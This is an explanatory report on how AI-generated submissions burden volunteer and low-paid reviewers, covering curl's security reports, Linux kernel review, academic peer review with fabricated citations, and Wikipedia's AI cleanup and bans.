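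A before-and-after comparison like this one cannot show that AI caused the changes. Every project went through 2025, so there is no comparison group without AI, and anything else that happened that year, such as GitHub's growth, affects the same numbers. The researchers did not observe who used AI. Many developers already used it in 2023 and 2024, so the "before" period also includes AI use. Merge rates can also fall because maintainers become stricter or run out of time, even if code quality stays the same.

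As a test, Afroz and colleagues pretended that the change had come in January 2024. They found no effect on pull requests, which makes 2025 a more convincing turning point. But they did find an effect on issues, so issues must have been changing already. There were also 8.12% fewer issues in 2025 than the counterfactual predicted, although the researchers had expected more.

Merge rates fell by 3.45% among repeat contributors and by 18.18% among one-time contributors, but by only 1.06% overall, even though every contributor belongs to one of these groups. The mix of contributors barely changed, so a shift toward repeat contributors, whose work maintainers merge more often, is unlikely to explain the smaller overall fall. The researchers modeled each series separately, so their estimates don't have to add up. The direction of the fall is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

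*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey by the Linux Foundation, which supports many large open-source projects. The 234 respondents judged about one pull request in four to be low quality or AI-generated, and the estimate was close to one in three on projects with more than 50 contributors. These figures are impressions, and they count good changes written with AI together with bad changes written by hand, so the share of reviews that waste maintainers' time could be well below a quarter.

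If a review takes an hour and a quarter of pull requests are not worth having, maintainers spend an hour and 20 minutes reviewing for each good one. Respondents who use AI said that it cuts their reviewing time by more than 40%. If they are right, each review takes less than 36 minutes and each good pull request less than 48, which is still less than the hour it would have taken without AI or slop. But most maintainers also reported more contributions, so their total work may still have risen. On large projects, maintainers now worry more about burnout than about the quality of the code.

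Complaints about slow reviews were most common in large projects, although these might be expected to spread the work over more reviewers. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 practitioners how likely they were to adopt each of 11 remedies. The least popular was rotating the sorting of submissions or inviting the community to help with it, which 34% were likely to do, compared with 73% for stricter automated tests. Unlike automated tests, sharing the work requires additional volunteers with the time and expertise to do it.

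Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, counted pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI slop. They searched 10,000 popular, mature projects for pull requests with terms such as "slop" or "ai spam" in the title or label. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from only 76 projects, two of which accounted for about 42% of the total. This count is a minimum, because many maintainers reject bad work without labeling it and some delete it. Seven of the pull requests disappeared during the study.

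Maintainers closed half of the unmerged pull requests within about six hours, and the typical one received a single comment. This suggests quick triage more than long reviews, although the time until closure includes hours when nobody was looking at the request. Maintainers merged fewer than 1% of the pull requests, but this figure is not very informative because they would be unlikely to label a change they liked as slop.

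The reasons maintainers gave support the idea that correctness is only part of a review. They called 92 pull requests pointless and 76 duplicates, compared with 64 incorrect fixes and 42 that failed to build. In 117 cases the only reason they gave was that the code looked AI-generated, and in 439 they gave none. Quick judgments save time, but some careful contributors probably don't get a fair hearing.

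Maintainers labeled very few pull requests as slop before October 2025, when the monthly number reached 50. It climbed to 342 in May 2026 and then changed little, with 327 in June and 335 in July, when the data end. The supply of slop may have leveled off, or tired maintainers may have stopped labeling it. GitHub's limit on outsiders' open pull requests, introduced in June, may also have kept some of it out. The earlier rise is uncertain too, because "AI slop" became a popular phrase during the same period, and maintainers may have begun applying it to the kind of bad pull requests they were already receiving.

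### The security reports at curl

A false security report can take far more work to handle than a bad pull request, because someone has to prove that the danger isn't real. Curl is a useful example because Stenberg has published figures on its reports for years. He estimates that curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and kitchen equipment.

The project began paying for reports in April 2019 through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. By the time it stopped, researchers had found 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and earned more than $100,000. For years, somewhat more than 15% of reports turned out to be real, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. Afroz and colleagues describe the same decline as a drop from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty.

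Stenberg first tried to keep the bounty. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he added a question about AI use to the submission form, and people answered it honestly for three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough. The bounty closed at the end of January 2026.

Money was probably part of the attraction, but it can't fully explain the rise in reports to curl. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg doesn't know why curl fared worse.

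Reports dropped off after the bounty ended. The team had moved to GitHub's reporting system at the same time, so the inconvenience of a new address may have contributed to the drop. The team disliked that system and went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. More reports then came in than before, and most were good. By April, Zorz reports, Stenberg was saying that curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports". Stenberg (2026) called the new period "high-quality chaos". daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos* puts the share of reports confirmed back at 15% to 16%, with signs of AI in nearly every report. Maintainers of other large projects, including Firefox and Django, described the same trend in an informal poll.

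When someone asked online what curl had changed in March, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Better AI tools explain why the new reports were accurate, but ending the rewards may already have driven away some of the people who sent invented ones. One project's history is not enough to separate the two effects.

The checking time per valid submission is *t*/*p*, where *t* is the time per check and *p* is the share of submissions that are valid. Robinson told Axios that a report might take a maintainer two to eight hours. The table uses two hours for every report and bases its weekly numbers on Stenberg's statement in May 2026 that reports were arriving at more than one a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024.

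| Period | Reports per week | Valid share | Checking time per valid report | Total checking time per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 1.5 | about 1 in 6 | 12 hours | 3 hours |
| 2025 | about 3.5 | about 1 in 20 | 40 hours | 7 hours |
| Spring 2026 | about 7 | about 15% | 13 hours | 14 hours |

If one report in thirty were valid, each valid report in 2025 would have taken 60 hours of checking to find. If each check took eight hours instead of two, all the times would be four times as long. Finding a valid report took about a third as much time in 2026 as in 2025, but the team spent twice as long checking reports overall.

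The table also leaves out most of the work that follows a valid report. Stenberg has to judge how serious the flaw is, write a fix, find out when the bug first appeared, and write a public advisory, discussing all of this with the person who reported it and the rest of the team. If this takes ten hours per valid report, the weekly total rises from about nine hours in 2025 to about 25 in 2026. In May the team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, already a record. By June 12 it had eighteen (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*).

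An accurate report can still be hard to classify. One Friday in April, the team confirmed a vulnerability and then decided it was an ordinary bug (Stenberg's weekly email, April 18, 2026). About 43% of the reports in 2026 were classed as "just a bug", according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Counting those as valid too, because they describe something that needs fixing, raises *p* to about 58% and lowers the checking time per useful report to roughly three and a half hours. By that measure the 2026 reports are well worth checking, although many of the bugs arise only from combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use.

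The team cannot ignore such minor flaws, because if curl refuses to assign a real flaw a number in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, the reporter can appeal and another body can assign one. In October 2026 Stenberg wrote that all the key maintainers felt overloaded and close to their limits. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) explains that since 26 October the project has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg expects this to spread the work on each report among more people, not to reduce it. It also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a known flaw, so part of the burden now falls on curl's users as added risk.

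Reporters can do much of the work themselves. Stenberg asks them for a short explanation in their own words, a proposed fix, and a reproducer, which is a small program that triggers the flaw. The team needs a reproducer to confirm the flaw and test the fix, so if the reporter leaves it out, the team has to write one. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's scanning tool to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. In rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run its own code on the user's machine. Tong's report included a complete reproducer, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours.

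AI companies' scanners sometimes find only less important problems. Stenberg went through 45 other findings from the same tool and counted five vulnerabilities, all minor, and 36 ordinary bugs. Three of the rest weren't bugs, and one had the facts backwards, so following its advice would have created the flaw it described. Only four of the 45 were useless, which is much better than in 2025, but someone on the team still had to read all 45 to identify them.

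In principle the maintainers could refuse all this work, but Stenberg says they feel responsible for software they have helped put on devices everywhere. In May he was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He asked the companies that use curl to pay for more developers but did not expect them to.

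### A reviewer leaves part of the Linux kernel

AI-assisted work has both helped and burdened the Linux kernel's developers. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reported in August 2026 that Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, credited AI review tools with an unusually large number of fixes. In October, the project stopped requiring contributors to label AI-assisted patches, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026). By November, Torvalds thought the worst of the surge in AI-prompted patches might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

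News came that same week that Lorenzo Stoakes, a long-time reviewer of the kernel's memory-management code, was giving up much of his reviewing. TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down* quotes his announcement, in which he blames the amount of AI-generated work. Stoakes has not left, despite the headline. He still reviews the areas he maintains but has stopped offering reviews elsewhere in memory management, including its Rust code.

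Stoakes is probably not strictly a volunteer, since his name appears beside that of Oracle, a software company, in the header of an email he sent in March 2026. But paid maintainers also have limited time. In an email from June, he responded to a set of 15 patches that he suspected, but could not prove, had come from AI. He wrote that he could not answer every problem in them and saw no need to, because the maintainers did not want the design. Rejecting the design was much quicker than checking the code line by line. Even so, he worried about how much work of this kind people could now generate, and mentioned that he was recovering from burnout.

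Kernel reviewers do not treat all AI-assisted work the same way. LWN's *Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets* reports that two large sets from established developers were received rather differently from the many patches sent by unknown developers. Reviewers know from experience that an established developer will answer questions and fix the code later, but they have no such experience with a newcomer.

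Torvalds and Stoakes may both be right, because the number of patches can fall from its peak and still be more than one reviewer can handle. The patches Stoakes no longer reviews will have to wait for one of his colleagues or go into the kernel after fewer people have read them.

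## Unpaid reviewers and editors who check research papers

Academic journals depend on unpaid checking at least as much as open-source software does, and large companies sell the reviewed papers. Universities pay publishers for access to journals or to publish in them, and also employ many of the people who review the papers.

### Who does the work and who earns the revenue

When a manuscript arrives, an editor decides whether it deserves a full review. Many editors are academics who do this part-time for little or no pay. They turn down unsuitable papers at once, which publishers call desk rejection, and look for two or three reviewers for the rest. The reviewers write reports, the editor decides, and the publisher's staff run the submission system and prepare accepted articles for publication. Early-career researchers, mainly graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors,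 do much of the reviewing, almost always without pay, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

Computer science conferences use a program committee instead. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, a large AI conference, assigned each paper one senior committee member and three ordinary ones. One of the three was a "reciprocal" reviewer, meaning an author who reviews in return for submitting. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) points out that at the main conferences on language processing, authors who deliver their reviews late can have their own papers rejected. Reviewing on those terms is more a condition of submitting a paper than volunteer work.

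Publishers' income is easier to trace than reviewers' hours. Elsevier, one of the largest journal publishers, is part of RELX. RELX's *Key financial data* lists 2025 revenue of £2,714 million for its scientific, technical and medical division, and adjusted operating profit of £1,035 million, or 38% of revenue. The division also sells databases and analytical tools, so not all of this came from journals. Thomson quotes an analysis that estimates the four largest publishers' 2024 journal revenue at more than $7.1 billion.

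A publisher that charges authors for each article earns more when it accepts more articles, while its unpaid reviewers only get more requests. In its *Form 20-F 2025*, a filing for American investors, RELX attributes the growth of its journal business to volume and adds that submissions are "growing very strongly".

### Estimating the unpaid hours

*A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) gives the standard estimate of reviewing time: reviewers worldwide spent more than 100 million hours on journal papers in 2020. It values the time of reviewers in the United States at over $1.5 billion, in China at over $600 million and in the United Kingdom at close to $400 million.

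Nobody records these hours, so Aczel and colleagues estimated their value from other numbers. The inputs in *A billion-dollar donation* imply about five reviews per published article, presumably because rejected papers need reviewers too, and six hours per review. American researchers published about 716,000 articles, which gives 3.6 million reviews and 22 million hours. The paper values each hour at $69.25, which is the midpoint between a postdoctoral researcher's salary and a professor's, divided by annual working hours. Multiplying the hours by this wage gives the $1.5 billion.

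The result depends heavily on these inputs. Thomson quotes an estimate by Graham Kendall of £27.65 million a year for British universities. That is about $35 million at 2020 exchange rates, roughly an eleventh of the British figure from Aczel and colleagues. Kendall assumes about half as many reviews, a third of the time for each, and half the hourly wage. The gap comes from different assumptions about how long a review takes and who writes it, not from a mistake in either calculation. Researchers have only rough evidence on both questions.

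Aczel and colleagues consider their figures underestimates because they cover only some of the world's journals. The breakdown by country is less reliable than the total because it uses the same number of reviews per article for every country. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) notes that reviewers in East and Southeast Asia are more likely to accept an invitation than those in the United States and Western Europe. The dollar values also price all this time at academic salaries, including evenings and weekends that no university pays for.

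### More papers than willing reviewers

The estimate is for 2020, and the load has grown a lot since then. Achim collects the publishers' own figures, which show that submissions to Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. Submissions to its competitor Springer Nature grew by more than 30% to 3.1 million, and the company published 539,000 of them, according to *Springer Nature’s 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value* (2026). Both companies receive five to six submissions for each article they publish. These totals count some papers several times, because authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal.

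Submissions have continued to grow in 2026. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (Dahl, 2026) reports that journals using ScholarOne, a widely used submission system, received 33% more papers in the first quarter than a year earlier. The increase was 81% at journals with fewer than 15 papers in the first quarter of 2025, and 20% at those with more than 1,500. Part of this difference is probably a statistical effect, because a journal that happened to have a quiet quarter in 2025 falls into the smallest group and tends to look busier a year later. But small journals also have the fewest staff, so even an ordinary increase is hard for them to handle.

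Editors have responded by rejecting more papers without sending them to reviewers. Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, calculates that these desk rejections grew by 72% between 2022 and 2025, while all decisions on submissions grew by 43%. There were 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. This saves reviewers work but moves the first check to editors, many of whom are also volunteers.

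Reviewers have also become harder to recruit. ScholarOne's records show that the share of invitations accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. The total number accepted stayed about the same, but the number of reviewers grew by 54%, so the average reviewer accepted about a third fewer. An editor now sends 4.5 invitations to get one review, up from 2.3 in 2018, according to Silverchair (2026), which owns ScholarOne. For every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer, and Silverchair counts this as lost time for authors too. An editor who invites one person at a time therefore loses about 18 days for each review.

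Silverchair concludes from this that peer review still works, though unevenly and under strain, and that editors often invite the wrong people. Invitations based on an existing relationship have the highest acceptance rate in its data. That is plausible, but relying on these invitations can also concentrate the work on people who find it hard to refuse. In Duck of Minerva's *How To Review Efficiently and Fairly* (2026), a scholar who received nearly 80 review requests in 2025 called reviewing a "part-time, unpaid job" and resolved to do no reviews in January.

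The small journal Web Ecology received 37 submissions in 2022, asked for 107 reviews and got 28, according to its *Journal statistics*. In 2025 it received 140 submissions, asked for 363 reviews and got 55. Submissions nearly quadrupled while completed reviews only doubled, and rejections rose from 29 to 114.

Verma reports that AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its program committee to 28,000 members. After removing papers that broke the rules, the organizers matched 22,495 of them to 24,854 reviewers in the first phase. At three reviews per paper, that is about 67,000 reviews, or roughly three per reviewer. If each took six hours, this phase alone used some 400,000 hours of unpaid work. AAAI describes its organizers as worried when the number of abstracts passed 30,000, but the review process did not break down.

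A conference can recruit reviewers quickly from among its own authors, as AAAI did from a pool of 75,000, but finding experts is harder. Sakai and colleagues write that language-processing conferences, facing a similar shortage, have lowered the qualifications they require of reviewers and often assign them papers on unfamiliar topics. Tripling the size of a committee therefore probably does not triple the amount of competent checking.

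A journal cannot require its authors to review so easily. The computational biologist Stephen Turner described the result in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (December 2026), after a journal rejected Turner's paper on software practices in bioinformatics without review. According to the rejection letter, which listed no faults in the paper, "our current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace". Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for *PLOS Computational Biology* alone in the previous six months. Such a rejection shifts the burden to authors, including careful ones, who lose months and then submit the paper to another journal, which must also find reviewers.

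### What began before AI

Editors complained about reluctant reviewers long before AI could generate papers. At six journals in ecology and evolution, about 56% of invitations led to a completed review in 2003 and 37% in 2015, according to a study by Fox and colleagues that Achim cites. The decline was about 1.5 percentage points a year, compared with about 3.5 on ScholarOne. The two series measure different things, though, since some people accept an invitation and never send a report.

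The volume of research was growing too, from 3.9 million articles, reviews and conference papers in 2019 to 5.7 million in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit*. That is about 8% a year, and language models were widely available for less than half of that time. Publishers, and universities that reward long publication lists, had encouraged this growth for decades. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Manuscript Submissions Are Up! That's Good, Right?* (2025) argues that journals should stop treating rising submissions as success, because much of the recent growth consists of weak or flawed papers.

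AI is a better explanation for the acceleration since 2024. Growth of 20% to 33% a year is far above the earlier rate, and it came after researchers who adopted language models began producing more preprints than their peers. Dahl is more cautious and says the ScholarOne data can't be used to distinguish AI-assisted submissions from a real expansion of research, and nobody has yet separated the two. Without AI tools, journals would presumably receive fewer papers but still struggle to find reviewers, as they did in 2015.

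### Counting fabricated references

AI's contribution is easier to see in fabricated references, because a cited paper either exists or does not. Two large studies published in 2026 counted these fabrications in different ways.

The first, an audit by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, covered about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes its method. Of 125.6 million references, about 97.1 million carried an identifier, a number that leads to one particular paper. Software followed each identifier and compared the paper it found with the one cited. If they did not match, it searched for the cited title in four scholarly databases. The researchers then removed false alarms using more software and manual checks.

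The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. The true numbers are probably higher, because the audit left out the 28 million references without an identifier, where fabrications may well be more common. The audit also cannot show that a language model wrote each false entry. Badalova and Mayr mention deliberate manipulation and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, as other possible sources.

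Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the total number of fake references without identifying individual ones. They took 111 million references from three preprint servers and from PubMed Central, an archive of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical articles. They searched two large databases for each title and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works, such as websites, and repaired titles that the software had misread. After another database search and a search of Google Scholar, a small group of references remained unmatched.

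Some real references also have no match, because no database is complete. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share of unmatched references before language models spread and counted only the later increase above it. By August 2025, that excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. Extending the trend to the end of the year gives an estimate of 146,932 false references across the four collections in 2025.

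Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 false references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit confirmed in more than three years. The audit's count is close to a minimum, since it included only references with identifiers that had survived several rounds of checks. Zhao and colleagues also consider their figure a lower bound, because they ignored spelling mistakes and wrong dates. But it would be too high if something other than AI, such as a growing number of journals missing from the databases, had increased the share of unmatched references. The number of false references is therefore highly uncertain, but both studies find the same steep rise.

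### How many pass review

The *Lancet* count included only references in published papers. Zhao and colleagues also checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the false references were still there. This figure excludes papers that journals rejected, some perhaps because a reviewer noticed the fakes, so journals may stop more false references than it suggests.

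Moderators at arXiv are more likely to reject papers with false references, although nobody asks them to check references. Among 30,981 manuscripts they rejected, the rate of false references reached 2.2% by August 2025, more than four times the rate among accepted manuscripts. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of false references got past moderation. Among journals, rates were markedly lower in those with the highest impact and higher in those with the lowest, but Zhao and colleagues found no clear trend among the large majority in between.

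Sakai and colleagues looked at 17,842 papers from six language-processing conferences, whose reviewers know more than most about how language models fail. They found false references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. About two thirds of these papers had only one or two suspicious entries in a list of typically about 39, so a reviewer would have to know the specific literature to notice one.

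Their figures also show why a quick look is not enough. Software flagged suspicious references in 2,950 papers, and the researchers checked all of those papers by hand. Of the 77 papers with four or more flagged entries, 59 contained a fabrication. Of the 2,256 with a single flagged entry, only 123 did, so a person had to examine about 18 papers to find each one. Checking only the papers with four or more flagged entries would have avoided nearly all of the work but missed four fifths of the papers with fabrications.

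### Who can check most cheaply

At Thomson's figure of three minutes per reference, looking up twenty references adds an hour to each review. The typical paper in the study by Sakai and colleagues has nearly forty references, which would take almost two hours to look up, as long as Kendall allows for the entire review.

Reviewers would find few false references in that time. Zhao and colleagues estimate that one in 370 references in PubMed Central is false, so finding each one by hand would take about 18 hours. At the *Lancet* rate for early 2026, reviewers who spent an hour on every paper would need 277 hours to find one affected paper. If two reviewers check the list, and the paper later goes to a second journal with two more, four people each do the same hour of work. A reviewer's time is probably better spent reading the argument.

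Authors can usually check their references with much less work than reviewers or editors can. They know which papers they have read and which entries came from a chatbot, so they only have to look up the second group, and only once. But the authors most likely to cite false references may also find them hardest to recognize. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained false references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers, and single authors and small teams had higher rates of false references than large teams. Authors also copy entries from sources they trust. Sakai and colleagues warn that search engines and reference managers can already contain the fabrications, and they recommend giving authors a checking tool before submission instead of punishing them at once. Zhao and colleagues find that Google Scholar lists a growing number of nonexistent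 papers because other papers cite them. These listings make later checks slower and less reliable.

A publisher has to check every submission, including those from careful authors. But it can use software for the first pass and train staff to review what the software flags, which authors and reviewers can't do as efficiently. Current tools wrongly flag many real references, so a person still has to make the final decision. A reader of Thomson's post suggested that universities check papers before submission and attach the report. The university could then check each paper once, however many journals it went to.

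Checking therefore takes the least work when authors do it, provided they are honest and know their field. If an author is unreliable, publishers can do it with the least work. Reviewers would need the most work in either case.

### Should publishers pay?

Thomson argues that making publishers responsible is fair as well as efficient, since they profit from the journals and have paid staff. In *Authors, reviewers and editors should not be left to endure AI anxiety*, Zaki (2026) draws on experience in all three roles to extend the argument to AI use in general. Reviewers are expected to recognize AI-generated work without reliable tools, and Zaki has seen one reviewer suspect a legitimate paper while another found nothing wrong. People who write in English as a second language may suffer most, because polished prose now attracts suspicion. Zaki wants publishers to pay for better screening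 and administrative help, and doubts that relying so heavily on unpaid work is still defensible.

The publishers reply that they already invest a great deal in screening. *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report by their trade association, STM, describes a change from trusting authors to systematically screening millions of submissions. STM, which commissioned interviews with 18 experts at 13 organizations, says some publishers have integrity teams of more than 100 people. More than 50 publishers also use a shared screening service, the STM Integrity Hub. STM reports that the hub screens 200,000 papers a month and stops about 1,000 of them on suspicion that they come from paper mills. Reviewers would otherwise have received many of those papers.

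Much of this work addresses a different problem. STM describes the hub as a tool for detecting fraud, especially by paper mills. Zhao and colleagues found that false references are spread thinly over many papers that otherwise look legitimate, so a search for organized fraud can easily miss a genuine researcher whose paper has two false references from a chatbot. The teams are also small for the number of submissions. Springer Nature had 75 people working on research integrity in 2025. If each spent 1,700 hours a year only on checking them, they would have about two and a half minutes for each submission, less than Thomson allows for one reference. Other employees also do technical checks, and the company has a network of 180,000 editors, as *Putting Integrity at the Heart of Springer Nature* mentions, but many of those editors are the people Zaki wants to relieve.

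Thomson expects publishers to object that checking references is laborious and the tools are imperfect. A rough calculation suggests that Elsevier could afford the labor. Spending an hour on each of 4.2 million submissions, at the £22.40 that Kendall uses for an academic's hour, would cost about £94 million a year, or 9% of the division's profit. That cost would double if the papers had forty references each, and overheads would add to it. Elsevier published more than 795,000 articles in 2025, according to RELX's *Corporate Responsibility*. Checking only articles about to be published would cost about £18 million, but reviewers would already have spent their time on the bad papers. Software that cleared most references automatically would reduce either figure considerably.

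The argument is weaker for journals not owned by a large company. Dahl observes that the fastest growth has come at journals with part-time editors, volunteer boards and hardly any administrative support. A learned society with one journal cannot spread the cost of an integrity office over thousands of papers, though it could share a service such as the hub. Large publishers might pass the expense on through higher subscriptions and publication fees. Universities and research funders would then be paying trained staff for work that is now left to whichever reviewer agrees to do it.

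### Correct proofs that someone still has to read

Publishers' staff can look up references, but they cannot do the part of reviewing that requires understanding. The difference is unusually clear in mathematics, where even after a computer has confirmed every step of a proof, somebody still has to work out which idea makes it work and whether that idea would help with other problems. A long machine-generated proof can be correct and still give a reader little help with either task.

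Mathematicians use proofs to learn why something is true, so a proof that nobody has understood only partly serves its purpose. The valid share *p* of submissions may approach one while the time *t* to check each stays high. Rejecting bad submissions faster doesn't help a referee who has more correct papers than time to read them. An author who understands the proof can shorten the referee's work by explaining it well, but if the author hasn't understood it, the referee may be the first person who tries to.

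## Volunteer moderators who check public writing

Almost anyone can change a Wikipedia article, and the change usually appears at once, whereas journals check a paper before publishing it. Volunteers, known as editors, check the change afterwards if they notice it, so readers may rely on a false sentence before anyone has looked at it. Editors cannot test whether a sentence is true, so they compare it with the source it cites. Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires that readers be able to find the claim there.

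Volunteer checking works only if most writers have already checked their own work. Wikipedia's page on large language models refers to an "informal social contract" under which editors put enough effort into their contributions that others don't have to clean up after them. A chatbot lets a writer skip that effort and still produce a neat paragraph with footnotes.

### Comparing a paragraph with its sources

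In 2023 a few Wikipedia editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that finds and repairs AI-written text. They had noticed unnatural writing in articles and reproduced its style with ChatGPT, according to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. They began by searching for phrases that chatbots overuse. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) reports that they now also check editing histories and citations.

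The group's guide recommends starting with a suspicious sentence and reading the source it cites. If the source doesn't support the sentence, the editor checks the first version of the article and the same person's other recent additions, which may have the same fault. An article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real German and French works, but both were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature. An editor could learn this only by finding and reading the works.

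Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* covers 3,078 new articles created since 2022 through the nonprofit's programs, which teach students and academics to edit Wikipedia. The AI detector Pangram flagged 178 of them, and about half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month in summer 2025 checking those. If five people each spent 160 hours on this, the checking took about four and a half hours per article.

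Only 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that did not exist. More than two thirds attributed claims to real sources that did not contain them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. An editor who checked only that the sources existed would have missed most of the errors.

A claim that fails this check may still be true, so the editor has to find another source for it or delete it. Wiki Education concluded that its staff could have researched and written such articles in far less time. But it did not check a matching set of unflagged articles, so its figures can't show how much worse AI-written articles are than students' own. Wiki Education also paid its staff to do work that would otherwise have fallen to volunteers or readers.

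Sometimes the source supports the claim but is itself unreliable. The French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites that consist largely of AI-generated articles. More than 30,000 Wikipedia references lead to 2,187 of these sites, according to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). An editor who checks one of these references may find the claim in what looks like an ordinary news report. Next and the association Wikimédia France are collaborating on a moderation tool aimed at such sites, according to Truong's *IA et faux médias* (2026). A shared tool could save many editors from investigating the same site separately.

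### From quick deletion to a near-total ban

English Wikipedia's editors first made it quicker to remove pages with clear signs that the writer never reviewed the chatbot's output. Since August 2025, an administrator may delete such a page without the usual discussion, which can take a week. One such sign is a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user. 林 notes that a high score from an AI detector is not sufficient grounds for deleting a page this way.

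In November 2025, Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline against using large language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 20 March 2026, they replaced it with a much broader one that prohibits using the models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may accept a model's suggestions for refining their own writing if they review them and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance.

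404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that more and more administrative reports concerned language models and that editors "were being overwhelmed". The complaint is an impression and doesn't count the pages or hours involved. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support for the stronger rules in a discussion among more than 40 editors, a tiny part of Wikipedia's community. People who clean up AI text had more reason to take part than newcomers who use it.

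Some Wikipedia editors had resisted a ban on AI-generated content for years. In 2023 the community considered one too harsh because AI helped people work faster, and longtime editors such as Andrew Lih worried that Wikipedia was becoming reflexively hostile to change. Later proposals failed because editors who agreed that a rule was needed found the drafts too vague or too rigid, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026). The German edition's ban, which also covers discussion pages, passed in February 2026 by 208 votes to 108, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*.

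Under English Wikipedia's ban, AI-written text now breaks the rules even if it is correct, so an editor who finds a chatbot's reply in an article can remove it without reading the sources. Other cases are harder because, under the same guideline, a writer's style alone does not justify sanctions. Editors should also consider whether the text meets Wikipedia's content policies, which requires reading the sources.

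Since September 2026, the English edition's editing software has also warned people when they paste in text containing a chatbot's hidden formatting data. The warning takes no volunteer time and appears before anyone else has to read the text, but writers can ignore it.

### An AI translator on Korean Wikipedia

Korean Wikipedia has about a tenth as many articles as the English edition but only 2.5% as many active contributors, according to one of its editors. Many of its articles are translations, and in 2025 a Korean editor built an AI tool called WikiVault to speed up translation. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with ten WikiVault users and an analysis of Korean Wikipedia's editing records.

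Only 55 people used WikiVault in its first ten months, but they created 7,607 articles with it, 11.1% of all new ones, and supplied 27% of the added text. One newcomer said he might have dropped out without it. Another editor translated an article after intending to for two decades. An outright ban would have prevented this work along with careless contributions.

Nearly 80% of the users had made more than 1,000 edits before they first tried the tool, yet reviewing fell behind. One interviewee compared each translation with the English original and Google Translate. Another usually published immediately and planned to review the text later. A third trusted the English article's references because some sources were hard to obtain in Korea.

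At one point the list of unreviewed translations had 3,366 articles, though WikiVault may not have produced all of them. If a review takes an hour and twenty editors each give five hours a week, clearing that list would take about eight months. The editors formed a team to work through the backlog, and in February 2026 they limited how many times a day each person could use the tool. Most of the people who produced the articles were experienced members of the small community that also had to review them, so the backlog can't be explained by careless outsiders.

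### Reddit, Stack Overflow and Clarkesworld

Reddit consists of separate discussion communities, each with volunteer moderators who set and enforce its rules. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) reports interviews with moderators of communities such as r/food, which had 23 million members, and r/AskHistorians, which had 1.8 million. Their concerns varied with the purpose of the community. Moderators of r/AskHistorians worried most about inaccurate information, those of r/food about lower quality, and those of r/politics about strained relationships.

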